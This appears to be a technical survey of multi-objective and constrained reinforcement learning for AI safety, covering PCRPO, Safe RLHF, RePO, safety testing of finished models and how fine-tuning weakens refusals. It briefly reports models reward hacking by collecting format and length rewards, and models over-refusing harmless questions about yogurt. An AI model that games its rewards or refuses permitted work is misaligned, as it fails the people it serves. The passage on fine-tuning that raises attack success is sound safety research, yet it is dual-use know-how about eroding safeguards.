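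Using several rewards creates another way for training to fail. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the combined reward rose while answer accuracy fell, because the model collected the rewards for format and length. The paper attributes this to fixed weighted sums, which can give the same total to very different combinations of rewards, and says it can happen even when each reward is valid.

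Errors in the proxies can also reverse which model dominates. Suppose the helpfulness reward model adds one point to people's rating for every 100 words, and the harmlessness reward model adds two points if an answer contains a warning. Model D writes 400 words with a warning, and model E writes 100 words without one.

| Model | Helpfulness (people) | Harmlessness (people) | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (reward model) |
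|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

People would find E better on both counts, but D dominates E on the reward models' scores. The weighted sum of those scores is higher for D under every preference vector, so a user couldn't get E by changing the weights.

### Newer steerable methods

*Which Preferences to Train On?* introduces MAESTRO, a method that puts the preference in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It trains one model by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, focusing on the preferences that currently score lowest. This should reduce the risk that training neglects a few preferences. However, a low score doesn't show whether training neglected a preference or no model could do well on it. Putting the preference in the prompt also makes it harder to restrict, since users might add their own instructions.

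The paper makes more cautious theoretical claims than Panacea does. If one model comes within ε of the best possible score for every preference vector, it is also within ε of the best worst-case result. For preference vectors that give every objective some weight, the model is also approximately Pareto optimal. The paper doesn't prove that training finds such a model, and it states that the result covers only the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach.

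The experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table shows hypervolumes averaged over five random seeds. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its separate models on mixtures of the rewards.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
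| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly led on the first two pairs and was level with Bone Soups on the third. Panacea ranked below Rewarded Soups on all three, the reverse of Zhong and colleagues' result with Llama 2 on BeaverTails. The MAESTRO team had to reimplement Panacea, which might explain the difference. Either way, the ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on implementation and tuning.

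In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent a preference as a direction in the space of reward scores and fine-tune on answers close to that direction. They say this gives access to every part of the front, including parts that weighted sums miss. But their front consists of training answers, which they rank by reward-model scores even when the answers respond to different prompts. Training on undominated answers doesn't guarantee an undominated model. ParetoHqD also fine-tunes a separate model for each preference.

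*MATO* (2026) steers a model without training it, by combining token scores for each objective as it generates text. The paper reports a better empirical front for helpfulness and humour than other training-free methods. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a single model with several output heads and tests the method on datasets where the true front is known. Comparing results with a known front is a more direct check than hypervolume, but it isn't possible for real conversations.

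The MAESTRO team also rescored the answers from every method with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC, which puts target rewards in the prompt, fell far behind. On one dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them.

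## Reward and safety cost in simulated robots (PCRPO)

Panacea lets a developer give harmlessness more weight, but no weight sets a maximum on harm. Researchers who train simulated robots often write a maximum into the problem itself. A robot follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Every action earns a reward and may incur a cost. The reward might be forward speed, and the cost might be 1 for each time step in which the robot moves too fast. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the aim is to find the policy π that solves

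maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost, usually with later steps counting for less, and b is the cost limit. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### The limit and the Pareto front

Suppose a robot has one parameter, its speed v, which ranges from 0 to 10. Its total reward is 12v and its total cost is v². Going faster always raises both, so every speed is Pareto optimal for high reward and low cost, and also Pareto stationary.

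The best speed depends on the limit. It is 5 if the limit is 25, and 8 if the limit is 64. A speed of 9 has a cost of 81 and breaks both limits. A speed of 2 meets both but earns less than half the reward possible under the stricter limit.

The standard conditions for a constrained optimum show what Pareto stationarity leaves out. For some multiplier μ ≥ 0,

∇V_r = μ∇V_c, V_c ≤ b and μ(V_c − b) = 0.

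The first condition implies Pareto stationarity, by the weighted-sum argument. The limit b appears only in the other two conditions, so a theorem that proves only Pareto stationarity does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

Primal-dual methods train on V_r − μ(V_c − b), raising μ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO, 2017) handles the limit within each update. *CSPO* (2026) gives the general form of this problem: maximise the expected gain in reward while keeping the current cost plus its predicted change within the limit. CRPO (2021) is simpler. It raises the reward while the policy meets the limit and lowers the cost when it doesn't.

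### A zone around the limit

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CRPO's switching makes training swing back and forth near the limit. A step that raises the reward can undo an earlier step that cut the cost. Their method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), adds a zone around the limit where each update optimizes both reward and cost. Two slack values, h⁺ ≥ 0 and h⁻ ≤ 0, set the edges of the zone.

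| Estimated cost | What PCRPO does |
|---|---|
| Above b + h⁺ | Lowers the cost only |
| Between b + h⁻ and b + h⁺ | Works on both reward and cost |
| Below b + h⁻ | Raises the reward only |

Let g_r be the gradient of the reward and g_c the gradient of the negative cost, so that moving along g_c makes the robot safer. Inside the zone, PCRPO combines the two gradients as PCGrad does. When the gradients conflict, PCRPO moves along (g_r⁺ + g_c⁺)/2, where g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ are g_r and g_c after projection.

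In the speed example, the two gradients are always exactly opposite, so both projections are zero and the robot's speed stops changing as soon as it enters the zone. With a limit of 25 and slack values of 5 and −5, a robot that starts too fast slows down until its cost is just under 30, then stays at that speed, still above the limit. One that starts from rest speeds up until its cost is just over 20, then stays there. Real policies have many parameters, so exactly opposite gradients are rare, but nothing in the update moves the cost towards the limit b.

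The slack values therefore strongly affect safety. If h⁺ is infinite, PCRPO never optimizes only the cost, and the robot in the example could stay at a speed of 10. If h⁺ is zero, PCRPO optimizes only the cost whenever the estimated cost is over the limit. The paper's main text swaps the rules for these two settings, but the algorithm in its appendix agrees with the table above.

Gu and colleagues also describe a version in which the slack shrinks to zero during training. As printed, however, the algorithm removes 1/T of the current slack at each of T steps, which would leave about 37% of the initial slack at the end.

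### Is a longer update better?

To justify the projection, Gu and colleagues argue that the projected update is longer than the plain average when the gradients conflict, and is therefore more effective. When the gradients have equal length, the first part is true, because

g_r⁺ + g_c⁺ = (1 − cos θ)(g_r + g_c),

where θ is the angle between them. But the direction is then exactly the same. At 120 degrees, the projected step is 1.5 times as long, and raising the learning rate by half would do the same thing.

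Projection changes the update's direction only when the two gradients differ in length, and in that case the claim about length can be false. The proof assumes that adding positive multiples of the two gradients must make the update longer, but when the gradients conflict, this can make it shorter. The table compares the two updates for three pairs of gradients.

| Reward gradient | Safety gradient | Length: plain average | Length: projected | Change in cost: plain average | Change in cost: projected |
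|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| (5, 0) | (−2, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| (10, 0) | (−1, 1) | 4.53 | 3.91 | +4.0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, only the projected update lowers the cost, so choosing the other update because it is longer would be a mistake. Projection is useful because it stops a long reward gradient from overriding the safety gradient.

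An update's original length may not matter in practice. PCRPO's settings include a target for how far each update should move the policy, measured by KL divergence, and methods of this type usually rescale their updates to meet such a target.

Gu and colleagues also compare PCRPO with gradient surgery, which they describe as projecting only the safety gradient. That version leaves the reward gradient unchanged, so the safety cost can still rise. But PCGrad, the actual gradient surgery method, projects both gradients, so PCRPO's better results here are weak evidence that it outperforms PCGrad.

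### What the convergence theorem bounds

PCRPO's main theorem concerns f = V_r − V_c, the reward minus the cost. It assumes that the gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance moved, that the step size η is at most 1/L, and that θ is at least 90 but less than 180 degrees. One projected step then raises f by at least

(η sin² θ / 8)(3‖g_r‖² + 3‖g_c‖² + 2 cos θ ‖g_r‖‖g_c‖).

This bound is correct for exact gradients, and a second theorem gives a similar one for smaller angles. Both theorems bound the gain from a single step. Neither involves the cost limit b or bounds the cost of the final policy, the average cost over training or the cost of a policy chosen from the run.

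The cost can rise while f improves. Suppose that L and η are both 1, the angle is 120 degrees, the reward gradient has length 10 and the safety gradient has length 1. The theorem guarantees that f rises by at least 27. A reward increase of 37.5 and a cost increase of 10 would satisfy that guarantee.

Gu and colleagues say the theorem also shows that the method will "converge to the optimal performance". This doesn't follow from improvement at each step, since the improvements can shrink to zero as the gradients become opposite. Reaching the optimum would not ensure safety either. In the speed example, reward minus cost is highest at a speed of 6 whatever the limit is, and the cost there is 36. The theorem also doesn't cover the steps that only lower the cost. With the gradients in the last row of the table, a small step of this kind lowers f, although it is the right step for a robot far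 over its limit.

The same group proved a more useful result in *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024), for a method with several rewards and separate cost limits. When no estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, the method improves the rewards. Otherwise, it lowers one of the costs that do. At the end, it picks a policy at random from those that passed this check. The expected cost of that policy is at most the limit plus the tolerance, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates.

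That theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the policy has a separate parameter for each state-action pair. Its guarantee on rewards is weaker because it bounds only the smallest shortfall among the rewards, relative to a safe Pareto optimal policy. The chosen policy could do much worse on the other rewards.

### How PCRPO performed

Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO on their own benchmark, Safety-MuJoCo, and on tasks from Omnisafe, an existing benchmark. They present final rewards and costs only as graphs. The table gives the limits they set and their description of the results.

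| Task | Cost limit | Cost above which PCRPO works on cost alone | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (Safety-MuJoCo) | 40 | 45 | Better reward and cost than CRPO |
| Humanoid standing up (Safety-MuJoCo) | 1,200 | 1,500 | Better reward and cost than CRPO |
| Hopper (Omnisafe) | 25 | 25 | Safe, with more reward than three rival methods |
| Ant (Omnisafe) | 0.5 | 0.75 | Safe, with reward comparable to rivals |

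Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO's policies met the cost limit on the two Omnisafe tasks, while two of the three rival methods did not. The third, PCPO, was also safe on Ant but earned less reward. For the Safety-MuJoCo tasks, they compare PCRPO with CRPO but don't state in the text whether the final costs were below the limits.

Another test on the walker suggests that the slack values determine where the safety cost settles. The cost settled at "the boundary" of the zone when the slack was fixed at 20 on either side of the limit, and at the limit itself when the slack shrank during training.

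In the Safety-MuJoCo comparisons with CRPO, safety training began only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration, so the policies were not always safe during training. This delay is acceptable in a simulation but could be dangerous for a physical robot.

The costs are also loose proxies for safety. Gu and colleagues say Safety-MuJoCo covers the robot's health, such as whether it falls. But the walker's cost is the sum of its squared actions, which measures effort, so a walker could stay within its cost limit and still fall over. The humanoid's cost combines effort with the forces on its body.

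### When stationarity implies optimality

In some reinforcement learning problems, a Pareto stationary policy is guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal. This is because the set of reward totals that policies can achieve is convex, so any point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and one discount factor for all objectives, where the policy can be any rule that gives fixed action probabilities in each state.

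The proof can use the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The total reward for each objective is a weighted sum of these shares. Averaging the shares of two policies gives the shares of a third policy, and its reward on each objective is the average of the two policies' rewards. If some policy beats the current one on every objective, a small shift from the current shares towards the better policy's shares improves every objective in proportion to the size of the shift.

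The current policy therefore can't be Pareto stationary if training can adjust the probabilities in each state separately and the robot may start in any state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) makes the same assumption about starting states and shows that the achievable totals then form a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies without randomness.

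An example from Lu and colleagues shows why training must be able to adjust the policy in several states together. It has two states and two actions, and the next state is always random. The policy starts by choosing each action half the time.

| State | Rewards for action 1 | Rewards for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| Second | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Changing the policy in only one state always improves one objective and worsens the other, but choosing action 1 more often in both states improves both objectives. With the paper's discount factor of 0.5 and two equally likely starting states, always choosing action 1 raises the totals from (10.5, 4.5) to (11, 6).

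Convexity lets weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front, as with Hu and colleagues' random mixtures, but weighted sums are an unreliable way to meet a cost limit. Suppose a fast action has reward 10 and cost 10, a slow one has reward 4 and cost 2, and the limit on average cost is 5. The best policy within the limit uses the fast action 37.5% of the time and has an average reward of 6.25. With a weight of 0.75 on cost, every mixture of the two actions gets the same score, so the weighted sum can't single out that policy. With a slightly lower weight, the highest-scoring policy always uses the fast action, which has twice the permitted cost.

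The favourable case doesn't cover neural policies. Robots usually have continuous states and actions, and a network shares its parameters across states, so changing its behaviour in one state affects others. The network may also be unable to represent the mixtures that the argument needs. For example, PCRPO's policies for Omnisafe drew their actions from a normal distribution. Such a policy can't steer sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half without often going straight ahead, where there might be an obstacle.

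### The guarantee for MOCHA

*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for training on a limited number of samples. Its algorithm, MOCHA, learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective and combines the gradients with a version of MGDA that incorporates the user's weights.

For a policy chosen at random from the run, the theorem bounds the expected squared length of a weighted average of the policy's gradients by a constant times ε, plus an error from the reward estimates. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², so making the average gradient ten times shorter takes about 10,000 times as many samples. The error from the estimates doesn't shrink with more data if the linear functions that MOCHA uses can't represent the true values.

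This is a guarantee of approximate Pareto stationarity, and Hairi and colleagues describe it accurately. There is no cost limit in the problem.

Even in the favourable case, a policy can be close to stationary but far from optimal. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between action A, which earns 1 on both objectives, and action B, which earns 0 on both. It chooses A with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = −5, it earns less than 0.01 on each objective, although it could earn nearly 1 on both. Both gradients are about 0.0066, so each has a squared length of about 0.00004, and the policy would satisfy a theorem that guarantees only small gradients.

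Hairi and colleagues tested MOCHA on records from a video app, with five objectives including clicks, viewing time and few dislikes. MOCHA did best on three of the five. It reduced dislikes by 42% compared with a policy that imitated the recorded recommendations, but another method reduced them by 49%. Some of the tests put all the weight on one objective, but the theorem requires every objective to have a positive weight.

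### Later methods and the cost limit

More recent work still combines reward and cost gradients but tries to control the result better. *KFCPO* (2025) balances the two gradients according to how close the policy is to the cost limit, though its updates can still contain a small component that works against lowering the cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses MGDA to choose exploratory actions, so that a robot in an unsafe region looks for actions that improve both reward and cost. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on policies already at the limit, where a step that raises the reward may push the cost over it.

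In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out that PCRPO "certifies only the summed objective". Their method also projects conflicting gradients, but it divides each by its length before adding them, which gives the same direction as MUNBa. They prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough fixed step size, every update made under conflict raises the reward and lowers a measure of risk. They also prove that the policy gets close to the lowest possible risk in a limited number of steps.

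This measure concerns whether the robot will ever break a safety rule, so it is stricter than a limit on average cost. For a policy without randomness in a predictable environment, it is zero exactly when the robot never breaks a rule. In an emergency-braking test, the trained policy was safe from every starting state tested and fell short of optimal performance by 1.05% on average. But training uses estimated gradients, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the policies tested.

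Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object to treating safety as just another objective, because whether the policy is safe then depends on how the objectives are weighted. They call a policy safe Pareto optimal if it meets every cost limit and no other policy that meets them dominates it on the rewards. An unsafe policy may still dominate it, so removing the unsafe policies from an ordinary Pareto front can miss some safe Pareto optimal policies.

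The algorithm estimates both costs and rewards at the high end of what the data allows, so it explores without taking risks on cost. With high probability, every policy it runs during training meets the limits. The policy it returns also meets them, and its distance from the optimum for the user's chosen trade-off shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes.

PCRPO lacks this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm must also start with a policy known to stay strictly within the limits, such as a cautious hand-written controller for a car. Without one, it must first find a safe policy, and it may exceed the limits by a bounded total amount during that search.

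## A limit on average harm (Safe RLHF)

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies to chatbots the kind of cost limit that researchers set for simulated robots. It trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a limit. Unlike Pareto optimality, this limit specifies a level of safety, and developers can estimate whether a finished model meets it by scoring the model's answers.

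### Separate scores for help and harm

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate rankings (69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

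The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the safety data train a cost model C. The cost model's loss has two parts. The first pushes the cost of the more harmful answer in each pair above the cost of the other. The second pushes costs above zero for answers marked harmful and below zero for answers marked safe, so zero is the border between them.

Dai and colleagues would ideally require every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limit the average instead:

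maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b.

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and b is the limit. Their primal-dual method trains the model on R − λC and adjusts the multiplier λ as training goes on:

new log λ = log λ + αλ(average cost − b).

If the limit is −3, the average cost is −1, λ is 1 and α is 0.04, then λ rises by about 8%. One round of Safe RLHF has five steps:

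1. Collect prompts. From the second round, these include prompts that researchers wrote to make the current model misbehave.
2. Have the current model write three to six answers to each prompt, and have crowdworkers label and rank them.
3. Train the reward and cost models on these judgements.
4. Train the language model with PPO. For each batch of new answers, combine the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c into (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), update the model, then update λ from a moving average of recent costs.
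5. Use the resulting model to start the next round.

Suppose an answer has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1, so it is more helpful but also more harmful than average. At λ = 1, its combined advantage is 1, and training makes the answer more likely. At λ = 5, its combined advantage is −0.33, and training makes the answer less likely.

### How Safe RLHF performed

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also preferred the final model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because people judged the answers, these results don't depend on the cost model being accurate. But each round also added new data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone.

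A more direct comparison replaced λ with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100, and Safe RLHF had a better balance of win rates than any of them, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, training with λ fixed at the right value would have the same optimum as Safe RLHF. This is because Safe RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which leaves exactly one best policy for each value of λ if the model can represent any policy. The weights they tested jump from 2 to 5, so a better one may lie in between. Safe RLHF's practical advantage is that it looks for the weight during a single run.

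### What meeting the limit guarantees

Model A from the earlier example is Pareto optimal but complies with 30% of harmful requests, so a limit of 5% would exclude it. The same limit would allow C, which complies with 3%, even though B dominates C. An exact solution to the constrained problem would be at least weakly Pareto optimal, because any model with more reward and less average harm would also meet the limit and would therefore be a better solution.

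The limit applies to the cost model's scores. The sign of the cost matched the human safety label 86% of the time on test data from all three rounds. Training against those scores may also make them less reliable, as happens with reward models.

A limit on average cost only loosely constrains the probability of harmful answers, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control that probability. Suppose the lowest possible cost is −20. A model could then meet a limit of −3 with nearly 85% of its answers scoring slightly above zero, as long as the rest scored −20.

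An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If a model's answers have a cost of −1 on 99 prompts and 50 on the hundredth, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero.

### Penalising each harmful answer

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5 even though the second answer is unsafe. The classification part of Safe RLHF's cost model treats a cost as the log-odds that an answer is harmful. Under that interpretation, the two answers' average probability of being harmful is 50%, while a cost of −2.5 corresponds to only 8%.

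Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces C in the penalty with max(C, 0), so very safe answers no longer offset harmful ones. In the example with 100 prompts, the average of max(C, 0) is 0.5, so the harmful answers now show up in the average. RePO trains only on reward when an answer's cost is zero or less, and on both reward and cost otherwise. Its multiplier never decreases.

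Peng and colleagues prove that, if the multiplier can grow without limit, this penalty is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most zero for every answer the model might give. The proof is correct, but an ordinary language model can't meet that requirement because it gives every possible sequence of tokens, including harmful ones, a nonzero probability. In practice, RePO also caps the multiplier, at 15 for one model and 80 for the other. It therefore penalizes harmful answers strongly but doesn't guarantee that it eliminates them.

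The penalty seems to help. The table shows average costs and safe-answer rates from the cost model, and safe-answer rates from GPT-4o on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model (%) | Safe answers, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
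| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers have a positive cost. RePO reduced this to 9% and slightly raised the helpfulness reward, which Safe RLHF lowered. Even so, GPT-4o judged more than a quarter of the answers from each of the two RePO-trained models unsafe.

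The models differed in more than the new penalty, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released, and for Llama, they trained RePO at 2.5 times Safe RLHF's learning rate.

Other methods constrain different parts of the cost distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the example with 100 prompts, the worst 5% have an average cost of 9.2, so the model would fail a limit of zero on that average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) aims to make the trained model no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. That protects against rare harm getting worse, but if the reference model is dangerous, the trained model may be equally dangerous.

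### Why the last model may break the limit

Primal-dual theorems often involve a second average, taken over all the policies that training visits. The developer normally deploys only the last one.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a policy's average cost x can be any number, its reward is also x, and the limit is zero. With a step size of 0.1 for both updates,

new x = x + 0.1(1 − λ) and new λ = max(0, λ + 0.1x).

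The correct solution is x = 0 with λ = 1. Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, the cost rises because nothing penalises it, and it is about 1.08 by the time λ reaches 1. λ keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, and the penalty is then so strong that the cost drops to −1.26. This cycle repeats about every 65 steps, with an average cost of about −0.06. That average meets the limit, but nearly half of the policies in the cycle exceed the limit.

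The updates to λ limit the average of x. Each step raises λ by at least 0.1x, so the average of x over the first T steps is at most λ/(0.1T), where λ is the final multiplier. If λ stays bounded, this limit goes to zero as T grows. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) also adds up the changes in λ to bound the violation averaged over all T policies. The argument does not bound the violation of the last policy in this way.

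A developer could get the averaged guarantee by saving every policy and picking one at random for each conversation. But in the example, nearly half of conversations would go to a policy that exceeds the limit.

This problem also occurs in less artificial settings. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), oscillation keeps the individual policies of earlier primal-dual methods from approximately meeting their limits. In simulations for *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the plain method's violations could keep accumulating at a steady rate when safer policies weren't allowed to cancel them out.

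Newer theorems cover the last policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the last policy from two modified methods converges to an optimal policy within the limit. One method adds terms that damp the oscillation, and the other, called "optimistic", uses a prediction of the next gradient. If the developer also sets a slightly stricter limit than necessary, the last policy can meet the original limit without any violation.

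A simple optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example above, the ordinary updates move x and λ about 0.5% further from the right answer at each step, until λ hits zero. With optimistic updates to both, the distance eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply this idea to language models. If π* and λ* are the optimal policy and multiplier, their Theorem 3.4 states that after t steps

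KL(π*, πₜ) + ‖λ* − λₜ‖² ≤ K ρᵗ⁻¹,

where K is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and that the starting model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that each update finds the exact best policy among all possible probability distributions, which is impossible for a large network.

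For real networks, their Corollary 3.10 adds an error term of up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error from inexact updates. If ρ were 0.99, that factor would be 200. The last policy is therefore guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the optimum, and some policies in that neighbourhood may exceed the limit on average harm.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit, while ordinary primal-dual training ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen large step sizes, with a learning rate about five times Dai and colleagues', to make ordinary training unstable, so the result doesn't show that Safe RLHF fails at its usual settings. They also applied the optimistic correction only to λ. In the example above, doing so would keep the swings at roughly the same size instead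 of removing them.

### Testing the finished model

Instead of proving that training converges, a developer can test the model that comes out of it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts before training. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains with a stricter version of the limit, then runs the finished model on the unused prompts and computes an upper bound on its average cost:

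U = sample average + t × s/√m.

Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a failure probability δ of 10% and a large sample, t is about 1.28. The method releases the model only if U is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The printed algorithm compares U with zero regardless of the limit, but subtracting the limit from each cost fixes this.

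The theorem says that the method will release a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit with a probability of at most δ. It assumes that the test prompts are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the prompts users will write, and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the normality assumption with known lower and upper limits on the cost, a₁ and a₂:

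U = sample average + (a₂ − a₁)√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

The table shows the results of both tests for a model with a cost of 50 on 1% of prompts and −1 on the rest. The results assume that the high-cost prompts make up exactly 1% of the sample and that costs always lie between −1 and 50.

| Test | Prompts | Margin added | Upper bound U | Passes a limit of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 100 | 0.66 | 0.17 | No |
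| Student's t | 4,000 | 0.10 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 4,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | No |
| Hoeffding | 13,000 | 0.48 | −0.01 | Yes |

With enough prompts, the model passes both tests because its true average cost is below zero. More data makes the estimate of that average more certain, but the model still does serious harm on one prompt in a hundred.

The normality assumption matters when harm is rare. Suppose the model has a cost of 50 on 2% of prompts and −1 on the rest, which puts its true average at 0.02, just over the limit. A test of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of the high-cost ones. The model then passes, so the error rate is already above the promised 10%.

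The 10% is the maximum chance that a model over the limit passes the test. It is not the chance that an answer is harmful, or that a model which passed is over the limit. If training always produced models over the limit, up to 10% of them could pass, and every released model would be unsafe. Testing more of these models raises the chance of approving one. A developer who tested ten, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, would have a 65% chance of approving at least one.

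The cost model is another weakness. Chittepu and colleagues omit the part of Safe RLHF's loss that separates safe answers from harmful ones at zero. The remaining loss depends only on differences between costs, so subtracting 5 from every cost wouldn't change it. But the subtraction would lower an average cost of 3 to −2, and the language model would then meet the limit of zero. That limit therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

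In their main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ at 10%, and no model exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the theorem, although a method with a true failure rate of 10% would also have no failures in 30 independent runs about 4% of the time. Every model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

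They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at five limits, using 4,000 prompts for the safety test. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

The same kind of test could limit the share of harmful answers if each answer were given a cost of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If human reviewers found 40 harmful answers among 4,000, an exact binomial test would put the true rate below about 1.2% with 90% confidence. If they found none, the bound would be about 0.06%. A developer could then set an interpretable limit that doesn't depend on the cost model's scale.

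Even this bound would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after release. Someone who looks for the 1% of prompts that produce harmful answers will get them far more than 1% of the time.

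## Fine-tuning without losing safety training (SafeGrad)

Safety test results apply to the version of a model that was tested, and many models change afterwards. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the data contains nothing harmful.

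### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. The table shows their results in percent, including tests with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small correction to each matrix.

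| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

LoRA preserved refusals well after 100 examples but much less after 5,000. Other abilities declined less than safety, but the losses were not trivial. The second model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after 100 examples when all its parameters were trainable.

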